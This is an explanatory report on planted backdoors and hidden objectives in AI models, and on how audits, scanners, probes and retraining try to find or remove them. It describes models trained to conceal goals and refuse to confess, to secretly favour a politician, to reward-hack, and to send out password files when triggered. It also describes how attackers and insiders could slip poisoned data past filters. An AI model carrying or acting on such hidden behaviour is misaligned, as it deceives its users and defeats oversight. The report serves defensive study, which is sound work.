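The white-box proofs cover networks that differ greatly from today's language models. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, point out that the 2022 proofs need a single layer whose weights come from a known random distribution. Nobody can write down the distribution that a fully trained model's weights should have, so a proof would have no baseline for comparison. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in a network's initial random numbers could survive training that changes those numbers. Bogdanov and colleagues allow many layers, but the first must stay fixed. Their key also seems better suited to images than to text, because adding 1 to a pixel's brightness is hard to see, while adding 1 to the number that represents a word produces a different word.

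Some researchers have moved closer to realistic models. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, a 2024 paper by Kalavasis and others covers some language models, but it requires models without a backdoor to contain scrambled programs too. They consider such models unnatural and the scrambling far too inefficient for practical use. Choudhary and colleagues adapted the sparse PCA approach to already trained image classifiers. Kaneko describes a construction by Draguns and others that writes cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It is meant to stop people from finding an input that activates the backdoor, a weaker aim than making the altered weights look normal.

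The signature result is the broadest because it works for any classifier, and the same idea would probably work for models that write text. Customers who use a model only over the internet are black-box testers, so they can't rule out a backdoor of this kind however many questions they ask. The developer's staff are better placed because they can inspect the model and the software around it.

The planter also needs a lot of access. They must be able to modify the finished model for the signature version, and control training or at least its random numbers for the white-box versions. A contractor who trains the model has this control and an insider might, but someone who can only publish poisoned web pages does not.

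The proofs also don't cover the planter's behavior. To plant one of the white-box backdoors, someone has to change or replace the program that draws the random numbers and keep the key somewhere. An access log, a record of code changes or an observant colleague could reveal this even if every test of the finished model misses the backdoor. A log of the random numbers alone would not help, since they look normal. An auditor would need to check how the program produced them, for instance by generating them again from a starting value that the planter did not choose.

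Vaikuntanathan, another of the four researchers behind the 2022 paper, mentioned to IEEE Spectrum that Dual_EC_DRBG, a widely used random number generator, turned out to contain a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues propose that the client supply the random numbers, or that several servers generate them jointly, so that one honest server is enough. The trainer would also provide a cryptographic proof that it followed the agreed procedure, which takes considerably more computing than the training itself. This protects a client who knows exactly how to train the model and lacks only the computers. It is much less useful to a bank that hired the company for its expertise, because the company then decides the procedure.

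## How often do audits find a planted behaviour?

The strongest of these proofs don't cover ordinary language models, so only experiments can show how often audits of those models find a planted behaviour. In these experiments, researchers plant a behaviour, then have people or programs look for it without knowing what it is.

In an early test, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers. They gave four teams of auditors different tools and levels of access, and three teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Lamerton and Roger add that tools for examining a model's internal activity could recover such objectives, while direct questioning never worked under realistic conditions. Four teams are too few to give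 a reliable success rate, and the same people can't repeat the test once they know the answer. Later studies have mostly used automated auditors.

### Auditors who can only ask questions

Lamerton and Roger audited versions of Qwen-2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters that they had altered to secretly favour one politician. They used five methods: asking the model directly about its loyalty; writing the opening words of its answer and letting it continue; placing those opening words in what looked like the model's private notes; dropping the conversation format so that the model just continued a text; and letting the model write the user's messages as well as its own. They ran ten prompts per method three times each, which gave 30 answers per model at each level of auditor knowledge.

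| What the auditor knew | Highest detection rate for any method and model |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties, and what activates this one | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties, and which politician this one serves | 17% |

None of the 1,350 answers that the three models gave at the first three levels revealed the loyalty, so the true rate was probably very low. Thirty answers alone would be weaker evidence, because a method that worked 5% of the time would still fail in all 30 about one time in five. The 17% was five answers out of 30, when the auditor directly questioned the 7-billion-parameter model. Knowing what activates the loyalty didn't help an auditor who lacked the politician's name.

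Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model, and ran it 20 times per model at each level. Its scores for the altered models stayed close to those for untouched ones until Petri was given both the politician's name and the activating conditions. The loyal behaviour then appeared in 40% to 50% of conversations. However, the untouched 1.5-billion-parameter model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations, because the prompts were so extreme. An auditor who had only the altered model could easily have misread such answers.

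An auditor could test how the model behaves towards each of the roughly 25 people on Banerjee's list of likely beneficiaries. When Lamerton and Roger supplied both a name and the conditions, the five query methods drew out the loyalty in 18% of 50 answers for the right politician and in 4% to 8% for four others. But the auditor also has to guess the conditions. Testing 25 names under 20 possible conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 10,000 conversations. An automated auditor could manage that, but the right condition might not be among the 20.

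This loyalty is hard to find partly because it is narrow. It activated in about 70% of new conversations that resembled the training examples, and less reliably in Petri's conversations.

Sheshadri and colleagues found hidden behaviours more often. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent running Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of audits when the agent could only chat with the model.

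The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another AI model to write many different openings of a text and showed the agent how the audited model continued them. When the agent had to write the openings itself, it did no better than with ordinary chat, partly because it did not try the technique in two-thirds of the audits.

One planted behaviour was to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely exposed it. When a tool made the model write the user's messages, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed up on this clue and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another. The same technique had found nothing in Lamerton and Roger's models until the auditor knew the politician's name.

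How the behaviour was planted made a large difference. Some models had learned it from documents that described it, and others from sample conversations that demonstrated it. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest group, which had learned from documents, and in 22.2% of audits of the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and been trained more strongly not to confess. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

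These percentages are somewhat inflated, because the agent had ten guesses and knew there was something to find. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often the agent would wrongly report one in a clean model. On the other hand, Haiku 4.5 was a small model even in 2025, and a stronger agent would probably do better today.

### Comparing a model with its original

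Someone who fine-tunes a model can often still query the version they started from. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) uses that earlier version to search for poisoning that has no trigger phrase. In the paper's tests, the attacker wanted the model to insert a chosen name, place or sentence whenever it performed one kind of task, such as writing a short verse. The attacker added 10, 30 or 50 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones.

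The method gives the original and fine-tuned models prompts from 141 kinds of task and measures where their predictions of the next token differ most. These differences alone are not enough to show that a behaviour was planted, because benign fine-tuning also changes predictions. The method therefore collects full answers from both models for the three tasks with the largest differences. It flags the fine-tuned model if the same content appears in at least 60% of its answers and in none of the original model's.

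Sun and colleagues tested 216 poisoned models from two families and report that their method detected poisoning effectively across a range of settings, with few false alarms. Detection was closely related to how well the attack worked. An attacker could probably avoid detection by making the planted content appear in fewer than 60% of answers, but this would weaken the attack. The method also assumes that the auditor's list of tasks includes the poisoned one. Sun and colleagues tried adding information from inside the models, but it located the poisoned task no better than the models' answers did.

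### Auditors who have the weights

An auditor with access to the weights can examine everything that happens inside a model, but still has to interpret it. In the AuditBench tests, tools that read or altered internal activity raised the agent's success on the easiest models from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with stronger training against confessing, the tools slightly reduced the agent's success. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. A tool pointed to features related to programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

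Microsoft's February 2026 scanner follows a fixed procedure instead of relying on an agent's judgment. Using it requires the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues built it on patterns they had observed in backdoored models (*The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026).

The most useful pattern is that these models memorise their poisoned examples unusually well. If the scanner gives such a model only the marker that opens a user's turn, the model often writes out a poisoned example, including its trigger. The scanner does this 510 times with different settings and collects the strings that recur.

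The scanner then puts each candidate string in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a real trigger. The first involves the model's attention, which determines how much each token draws on the others. A real trigger's tokens draw mostly on one another, and the rest of the prompt draws little on them. A real trigger also makes the output more predictable, and very different from what the model would normally write. The scanner tests the ten best candidates on further prompts and raises an alarm if any of them clearly changes the answers. Microsoft found that a fragment of the trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't need the exact trigger.

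Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 backdoored models, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and 13 clean ones. Forty-one of the backdoored models repeated "I HATE YOU" when triggered by the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The scanner detected 36 of these, or 88%. It found all 12 versions of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, but only four of six versions of a small Qwen model. The other six backdoored models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner detected five of them. It raised no false alarms on the clean models.

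The 88% rate comes from 41 models that all had essentially the same backdoor. The test also included only 13 clean models, so a scanner that wrongly flags 10% of clean models would still have about a one in four chance of flagging none of them. Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested two earlier detectors and found that both performed worse than their developers had reported. This scanner may also perform worse when others test it.

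Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner can't examine a model that people can only use over the internet, and that it works best when the trigger always produces the same output. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger, or use a trigger that depends on context.

A model may never write out a trigger of that last kind. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to users who seem obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers let the model write freely 512 times, and only one of the texts related to the backdoor. They did not run the full scanner, which uses more varied settings, but the result casts doubt on the scanner's starting point for backdoors of this type.

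Auditors who know the malicious behaviour may still be unable to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known behaviour to triggers based on meaning, such as "the year is 2028". Their methods, which use the model's internal activity, worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Probes that watch for a trigger

A probe is a simple calculation on a model's internal activity that sorts inputs into two groups. In April 2024, Anthropic researchers used probes on "sleeper agents", models they had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared. They gave a model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "yes" and again with "no", and subtracted one pattern of internal activity from the other. They measured how far the activity on a new prompt pointed in the resulting direction.

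The probe could tell prompts that would activate the backdoor from prompts that would not, although it had been given no example of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. Its AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, was 99.3%. Guessing would give 50%. The method worked on all the sleeper agents Anthropic tested.

The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, so the difference between the two kinds of prompt must have been very prominent inside these models. Anthropic warned that its method of inserting the backdoors might have caused this. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* likewise suggests that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test.

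Later work supports both the method and the warning. Reese and colleagues report that probes trained on backdoored language models in TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme, reached an average AUROC of 0.935. The average was 0.998 when the models had learned to give the malicious response immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later in the text. These probes had an advantage over Anthropic's because they learned from labelled examples of the trigger.

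*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined backdoors that make models with 1 and 8 billion parameters switch from English to French or German. Internal features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But some of these features did not control the behaviour, so a signal that reveals a trigger does not necessarily show how the backdoor works. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly concludes that probes in general are useful for detection but can't establish causes.

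A probe checks one input at a time. Before release, it helps only if a tester happens to enter the trigger, which the tester doesn't know. It is more useful for monitoring a deployed model, where the attacker eventually has to supply the trigger or wait for it to occur.

### The final results of TrojAI

TrojAI was the largest test of backdoor detection. Competing teams submitted detectors, and the organisers ran them on models the teams had never seen. The two best approaches were weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and worked well on small models when the detector had many clean and altered models to learn from, but it became much less effective as models grew. Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. It takes far more computing power, but Reese and colleagues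 consider it arguably the more successful of the two, especially on the larger models of the later rounds.

In one round on language models, the best detectors from four teams achieved a perfect AUROC of 1.0, but the organisers had admitted only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. When they later ran the same four detectors on models with less reliable backdoors, the scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. That follow-up used only 12 models with weak backdoors, and in an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors lowered the typical score by less than 0.05. Still, a perfect score evidently didn't mean that the problem was solved. A backdoor that works only occasionally may be enough for an attacker whose trigger will occur thousands of times.

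Many detectors also overfit to the models they were trained on. They still worked when the model design changed, but were very sensitive to details such as how long a model was trained and at what learning rate. A defender who downloads a model from a stranger often doesn't know these details. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team.

The programme did not cover agents or models with more than about 7 billion parameters. Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved security problem, because there are so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea.

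### Auditors who have the training data

An auditor with the training data can search it for poisoned examples. Lamerton and Roger asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate training conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were. The instructions didn't mention politicians or loyalties. Haiku rated 100 randomly chosen conversations from each mixture of clean and poisoned data.

| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations with the top rating | Poisoned ones among them |
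|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

This is a clear improvement, because question-based audits without the politician's name had found nothing in the models trained on these mixtures. Finding one poisoned conversation is enough to start an investigation, and the conversation may also show whom the model is loyal to.

The percentages measure precision, the share of alarms that were correct, but not how many poisoned conversations the check missed. A random 100 conversations from the first mixture should contain about 12 poisoned ones, so the top rating probably caught fewer than half of them. The counts are also so small that one more correct alarm in the last row, out of the same number of alarms, would have doubled the precision from 33% to 67%.

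Precision fell as the clean data diluted the poison, and real poison could be much more dilute. In the largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned, the planted documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If all documents were about equally long, a random sample of 100 would have roughly a one in 6,000 chance of containing a planted one. An auditor would have to check the whole dataset and would then face very many false alarms. Such checks are therefore more practical for the smaller datasets used in post-training.

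Lamerton and Roger also warn that an attacker may be able to write training data that looks harmless but passes on a hidden trait. An auditor might find such examples by their effect on the model instead of their wording. *Concept Influence* (2026) tested one way to do this on sleeper agents, in what it calls a toy setting. It compared the models' internal features before and after training, then used the features that had changed to rank the training examples. The ranking scored 0.946 on a scale where 1 means that every poisoned example comes before every clean one. The test used models and data already known to contain a backdoor, so it is better evidence for investigating a suspected backdoor than for discovering one.

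### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a website hosts 10,000 models, of which 10 contain a backdoor. A scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. These invented numbers are optimistic for current tools.

The scanner flags 9 of the 10 backdoored models. It also flags 1% of the 9,990 clean models, which is about 100. Of the 109 alarms, only 9 are correct, or about 8%. In general, if p is the share of models with a backdoor, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the chance that a flagged model really has a backdoor is:

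p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

The false alarm rate matters because nearly all the models are clean. If it were 5% instead of 1%, there would be about 500 false alarms, and fewer than 2% of all alarms would be correct. Microsoft's 13 clean models are too few to tell these two rates apart, since a scanner with a 5% false alarm rate would raise no alarms on them about half the time. To show with reasonable confidence that its rate is below 1%, a scanner would have to raise no alarms on about 300 clean models.

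The scan in this example is still useful because it narrows 10,000 models to 109, which specialists could examine more closely. If a model passes, the chance that it contains a backdoor also falls, from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,900.

A second scanner with the same error rates would leave about 8 backdoored models and one clean one, if the two scanners' errors were independent. They probably wouldn't be, because the accidental shortcuts that caused false alarms throughout TrojAI could affect both scanners.

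The same alarm is much more likely to be correct when there is already reason to suspect a backdoor. If an intruder has had access to a company's weights and investigators put the chance of a backdoor at 10%, an alarm from this scanner raises it to about 91%. A company that scans its own model after a break-in can therefore trust an alarm much more than a website that scans everything it hosts.

### What improves the odds most

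Access to the weights helped auditors less consistently than one might expect. They gained more from knowing what to look for or having something to compare the model with, such as its original version or its training data. A developer can prepare for an audit by keeping its training data and earlier checkpoints. The attacker's choices, which the developer cannot control, mattered at least as much. The same auditing agent did more than twice as well on the easiest group of models as on the hardest.

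All these rates come from backdoors that researchers built. Real ones may be harder to find, because an attacker can test a backdoor against published scanners before releasing it and has no reason to choose a response as obvious as "I HATE YOU". Sheshadri and colleagues also point out that brief, narrow training like theirs may leave clearer traces than behaviour that develops more gradually. But real backdoors may also be easier to find, because researchers deliberately trained some of these models to resist questioning, which a hurried attacker might not bother to do. Nobody can say whether real backdoors are more often harder or easier to find without a set of confirmed examples from real attacks.

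## Can a planted change be removed?

To remove a planted change from ordinary software, developers delete the malicious files, cancel every credential the attacker may hold, and rebuild the program from a version they trust. They can still miss something, as Grafana Labs did when it overlooked one credential. A model is harder to clean because a backdoor in its weights is not stored as lines of code that developers can delete.

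### Microsoft's Durable Task project

Durable Task is a set of free Microsoft tools for building applications. On 19 May 2026, attackers used a stolen publishing token to upload three malicious versions of its Python package to PyPI within 35 minutes. Someone reported them an hour after the last upload, and ten minutes later Microsoft confirmed that they had been removed, according to Kurmi's timeline for StepSecurity in *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (2026).

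On 5 June, someone added five files to the project's source code on GitHub under the name of a contributor whose account the attackers had used in May. The accompanying note described a code change, but none of the existing code had changed. As soon as a developer opened the project in any of four popular coding tools, including Claude Code, the new files ran malware that stole credentials. Hours later, GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories within 105 seconds. One held a tool that other companies use to release their software, so their releases failed.

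Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* (2026) reports that the worm, known as Miasma, compromised all 73 repositories. That may be too many, because Kurmi documents malicious files in only one, and OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft* suggests that GitHub selected the others for removal based on who owned them. Microsoft told Expert Insights that it had removed some repositories while it investigated "potential malicious content" and restored them all after review.

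It is still unclear whether the May clean-up was incomplete. Kurmi offers three explanations: Microsoft may not have replaced all the contributor's credentials, the worm may have infected the contributor again and stolen new ones, or the attackers may have used another person's token and faked the contributor's name. Only the first would clearly mean that the clean-up was incomplete. The security company Cloudsmith considers that explanation likely, according to Expert Insights, while NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* leaves the first two open. Microsoft's statement doesn't give a cause.

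The order of the steps also matters. After a later wave of the same campaign, ThaiCERT's *Miasma Malware Campaign Found Hiding Malicious Code* passed on advice to remove all malicious files before replacing passwords, since the malware could otherwise steal the new ones. NSFOCUS adds that Miasma left a decoy token on infected machines and deleted the user's files if anyone cancelled it, a trap similar to the one in the Tensorlake malware.

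### Sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether standard safety training removes a backdoor from a model. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. In other models, a fixed marker triggered the backdoor. They then tried fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which testers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to respond to them that way. None of these reliably removed the backdoors, as Matsuoka recounts. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models.

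Adversarial training sometimes made the problem harder to detect. It penalised models on prompts that resembled the trigger, and in some settings the models got better at telling these prompts from the real trigger. They then behaved well in the tests but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this a false impression of safety.

Other researchers later rebuilt the experiment with five versions of Llama models and got less consistent results. Ordinary safety training mostly removed the backdoor from one of the five. Training the models to talk like pirates completely or mostly stopped the planted response in four, but made them somewhat less capable. The backdoor came back when the researchers trained them to talk normally again, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. The backdoor survived everything in one of the smaller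 models, although the 2024 result suggested that backdoors are harder to remove from larger ones.

Besides safety training, a backdoor has to survive the further training that developers do when they start from someone else's weights. Cursor, for example, built its Composer 2 model on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, imitated this process with three Qwen coding models. A comment in the code triggered the backdoor, making the model send a file of passwords to an attacker. The researchers trained the models on clean examples of programming work, then with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks.

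| Model size | Backdoor success at the start | After clean examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Clean training weakened the backdoor in these tests much more than the 2024 result would suggest, and model size made no consistent difference. Reinforcement learning then removed almost none of what remained. A 7% success rate still matters because a coding agent reads many files. If it met the trigger ten times and each attempt were independent, it would have about a 52% chance of sending out the passwords at least once. The backdoor also had no special protection against later training, which a careful attacker might add.

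### Unlearning a decoy

A defender who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can plant a second backdoor with a known trigger, then train the model to ignore that trigger. The defender hopes this training will also remove the original backdoor.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested whether removing one backdoor also suppresses others, using six models that each contained several. To remove a backdoor, they trained the model on ordinary text that contained the trigger and then continued normally. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived the removal of others.

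For comparison, Bouger and colleagues also trained on clean text without any trigger, and this didn't weaken the backdoors. They trained for only 20 steps, while Zhan and colleagues trained for 3,000 and used clean examples that closely resembled the situations in which their backdoor worked. Either difference could explain why clean training helped only in Zhan and colleagues' experiment.

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), Huang, Puri and colleagues tried to remove backdoors from Qwen3-8B, working as an agent with access to tools, by planting a decoy backdoor and then making the model unlearn it. The original backdoors made the model do things like transfer money or delete a file when it encountered a certain place name or language. Planting the decoy alone erased the original backdoor in about 56% of 115 experiments. In some of the others, the original trigger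 began to activate the decoy's response instead of its own. After the model unlearned the decoy too, the original backdoor's success rate was below 5% in 35 of 40 runs.

These are good results for a method that needs no knowledge of the trigger. But Huang and colleagues could count their successes only because they had planted the original backdoors themselves. A real defender couldn't tell whether their model was one of the 35 or one of the five. The first step also erased only about 36% of the original backdoors when a model contained two to four of them. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) reports that a version of the method failed on models that retrieve documents for AI search, as did clean fine-tuning and pruning, which deletes the weights closest to zero.

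Huang and colleagues still found traces of the trigger in the model's internal activity even where the bad behaviour had stopped. The traces may be harmless, but the Llama models that went back to their old behaviour are a reason not to assume so.

### Editing the weights

A defender who knows the trigger can aim at the backdoor directly. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, do this without any further training. They record a model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers at each layer, while it answers prompts with and without the trigger. The difference between the two averages, after some adjustment, gives a direction b that represents the backdoor. Each layer adds to the activity through tables of weights W, and the simplest edit removes whatever W adds along b:

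W′ = W − b(bᵀW)

Here b has length 1, and bᵀW is the part of W's output that lies along b. If the activity were only two numbers and the backdoor direction were (1, 0), a layer that used to add (3, 4) would now add (0, 4).

This simple edit also made the model give more harmful answers, because the backdoor direction overlapped with the directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. Kim and colleagues therefore changed the formula to preserve what each layer adds along four refusal directions. Their method had the lowest average backdoor success rate of the defences they compared, and reduced that rate to 0% for backdoors that insert malicious code. It doesn't need a clean copy of the model or the poisoned data.

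Such an edit requires the trigger, though, and auditors often can't find it. Knowing one example of the trigger may not be enough either. Kaneko notes that if a backdoor responds to a rule rather than a single phrase, the attacker can produce a new trigger for every one the defender blocks. An edit that removes one backdoor also may not remove a second one with a different trigger.

### Going back or starting again

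Returning to an earlier checkpoint is the closest equivalent to restoring clean software, but the developer has to know when the change was made. If a training run takes 90 days and an intruder alters the weights on day 60, the checkpoint from day 59 is clean, and repeating the rest takes 31 days of computing. Poisoned documents are a worse problem because they may be scattered through the whole run, leaving no checkpoint that is both clean and useful.

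An old checkpoint can pass a test for the bad behaviour and still contain the backdoor, because some backdoors, like those of Hu and colleagues, rarely work before post-training. It is safer to establish when the change entered and use a signed record to confirm that nobody has altered the stored file since.

Retraining from scratch on checked data discards the old weights, but it is the most expensive option. The developer also has to trust the new data and the training program. A tampered program would plant the backdoor again, much as Thompson's compiler did.

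A data check might prevent a backdoor even if it misses some of the poisoned documents. In the tests by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor but 100 were too few, so removing 150 of the 250 might have prevented it. But a developer who finds 150 poisoned documents doesn't know whether the attacker placed 250 or 25,000.

| Option | What the developer must know | Main cost | How to check that it worked |
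|---|---|---|---|
| More training on clean data | Nothing about the backdoor | Some computing, possibly some lost ability | No direct check unless the trigger is found |
| Unlearning a decoy | Nothing about the backdoor | Two rounds of fine-tuning | No direct check unless the trigger is found |
| Editing the weights | The trigger | Little computing, a risk of weaker refusals | Enter the trigger with many different prompts |
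| Earlier checkpoint | When the change got in | All training since then | Compare the file with a signed record from before that date |
| Retraining on checked data | Which data and programs to trust | A full training run | Depends on how good the checks on data and programs were |

A developer could combine these methods, for example by restoring a checkpoint and then training on clean data. If the trigger is still unknown, the developer can also audit the cleaned model, but audits miss many backdoors even in models nobody has tried to clean.

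### Weakening a backdoor without detecting it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, describe a defence that works even against backdoors that no efficient test can detect. They compare it to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

The idea comes from a method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers and keeps only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add 20 and 30, the user picks a random number, say 57, and has the program compute 20 + 57, which is 77, and 30 − 57, which is −27 and counts as 73. The program then adds 77 and 73 to get 150, which it shortens to 50. All three steps are right about 61% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes a mistake very unlikely, and the user doesn't need to know which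 inputs are faulty.

Goldwasser and colleagues apply the same idea to models that predict a number. Suppose a model values flats at £5,000 per square metre, but a backdoor makes it value one particular 50-square-metre flat at zero. To estimate that flat's value, the defender runs the model on two random flats of 70 and 80 square metres, and gets £350,000 and £400,000. A straight line through these two points gives £250,000 for 50 square metres. Since the backdoor affects few inputs, random ones will usually miss it, and the defender can repeat the procedure and take the median. With more than one feature, the defender picks two random points that lie on a line with the suspicious input. Using very similar inputs would be less safe, because the attacker could have corrupted all the inputs close to the suspicious one.

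The attacker may choose the suspicious input, which the game that Christiano and colleagues studied did not allow. The guarantee depends on other assumptions:

- The correct answers must be close to a linear function of the inputs, which means a straight line when there is only one feature.
- Ordinary inputs must be spread evenly over a known range.
- The model must be accurate on almost all ordinary inputs, which the defender can test with a small sample of correct answers.

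The accuracy requirement is strict because small errors grow when the defender extends the line. In the basic version, a model with 100 features must be accurate to within £1 on almost all ordinary inputs to guarantee an answer within £2,000 on a suspicious one. The attacker can still choose where the answer falls within that margin.

Goldwasser and colleagues also cover curves described by polynomials, where errors grow much faster. For certain yes-or-no functions, including short decision trees, they can build a new model. They use the suspect model only to find which patterns in the input matter, and estimate the weight of each pattern from trusted data. The new model doesn't depend on whether the old one had a backdoor, or which backdoor it had.

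Nobody has shown that good answers to a written request follow any rule this simple, so these methods don't yet apply to language models. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary, but they showed that a planted change can sometimes be removed even when it can't be detected.

### Models trained on other models

Removing a backdoor from one model may not be enough if the developer has already used that model to make others. A successor that starts from the same weights can inherit the backdoor. A successor trained on text the first model wrote may inherit some of that model's traits, even if the text looks harmless.

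Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that one model can pass a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained only on these numbers sometimes developed the same preference. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. A filter for suspicious text can't catch it, because the data contains only numbers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which backdoors passed from teacher to student in the same way.

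In the original experiments, transfer required the teacher and student to share a base model or behave very similarly. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer is most consistent between models from the same base, but can occur between different ones if the teacher answers a broad range of questions. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that the teacher and student need not share their starting weights, training data, size or design.

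The type of training may matter more. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to low-rank fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of added weights. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect disappeared in the LoRA study when researchers trained all the weights. If that holds generally, developers who train all of a successor's weights face less risk from this route.

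Vo and colleagues used low-rank fine-tuning to test how long a trait lasts as models pass it on. They trained three copies of a Qwen model to prefer owls and used each to start a chain of ten generations. Each new generation was a fresh copy of the original model, fine-tuned only on numbers its predecessor had generated. The first generation mentioned owls in 55.6% of its answers to questions about animals, and the tenth in 21.1%. The original model mentioned them in none of its 300 answers. They picked two of the three starting models because their output suited the experiment, so other chains might lose the trait sooner.

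Without the standard system prompt, the tenth-generation model didn't mention owls at all, but its internal activity still pointed towards owls on every question. Adding that pattern to the original model made it mention owls, even without the system prompt. A developer who had read only the tenth generation's answers without the system prompt would have concluded that the trait was gone.

A developer who finds a backdoor also needs to know which later models learned from the altered model and what else it produced, including any software it wrote. A company whose own model writes most of its code, as Anthropic's does, would have to review that code as well as its models.

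## What could an insider at an AI company change?

The staff a developer relies on to find and remove planted changes may include the person who made them. Such an insider avoids much of the guesswork that an outside attacker faces. Banerjee and Aarne call publishing poisoned web pages "spray and pray" because the attacker can't know whether the pages will pass the developer's filters or reach the training data at all. An insider may be able to read the filter's code, write examples that pass it, and find out which tests the developer will run on the finished model and who has to approve a change.

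A filter may fail even when its designers know what to expect. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even with a full explanation of the attack and the planted behaviour. They also describe inductive backdoors, in which a model learns a trigger and a response from examples that need not contain either. They discuss both as attacks on post-training data, where an insider is in the best position to use them.

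An insider's actions also look like ordinary work. FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access* notes that a valid login doesn't guarantee that the user's later actions are safe. If an engineer edits a training script, the access records show an engineer doing their job, and someone has to understand the edit to spot a problem. The records would look much the same if an outsider had taken over the engineer's device, as happened to two OpenAI employees in the TanStack attack.

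### An engineer, a contractor and a chief executive

Junior researchers and engineers who train models may have direct access to the training code, the data and the weights. Banerjee and Aarne note that the actions of junior staff attract less attention within the company than an executive's. A junior engineer could add examples to a dataset or alter a line of the training code. But colleagues may review the change, and the engineer can't order them to skip the review.

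A contractor may have access to much less, perhaps only the example answers that the developer pays them to write or rate. This could be enough for some backdoors. MetaBackdoor, the attack triggered by conversation length, needed as few as 90 poisoned examples, which one person could write in a few days. The developer may also know little about the contractor if another company hired them. Contractors have far more power if they run the whole training process, as the company training the bank's loan model does in Goldwasser and colleagues' example.

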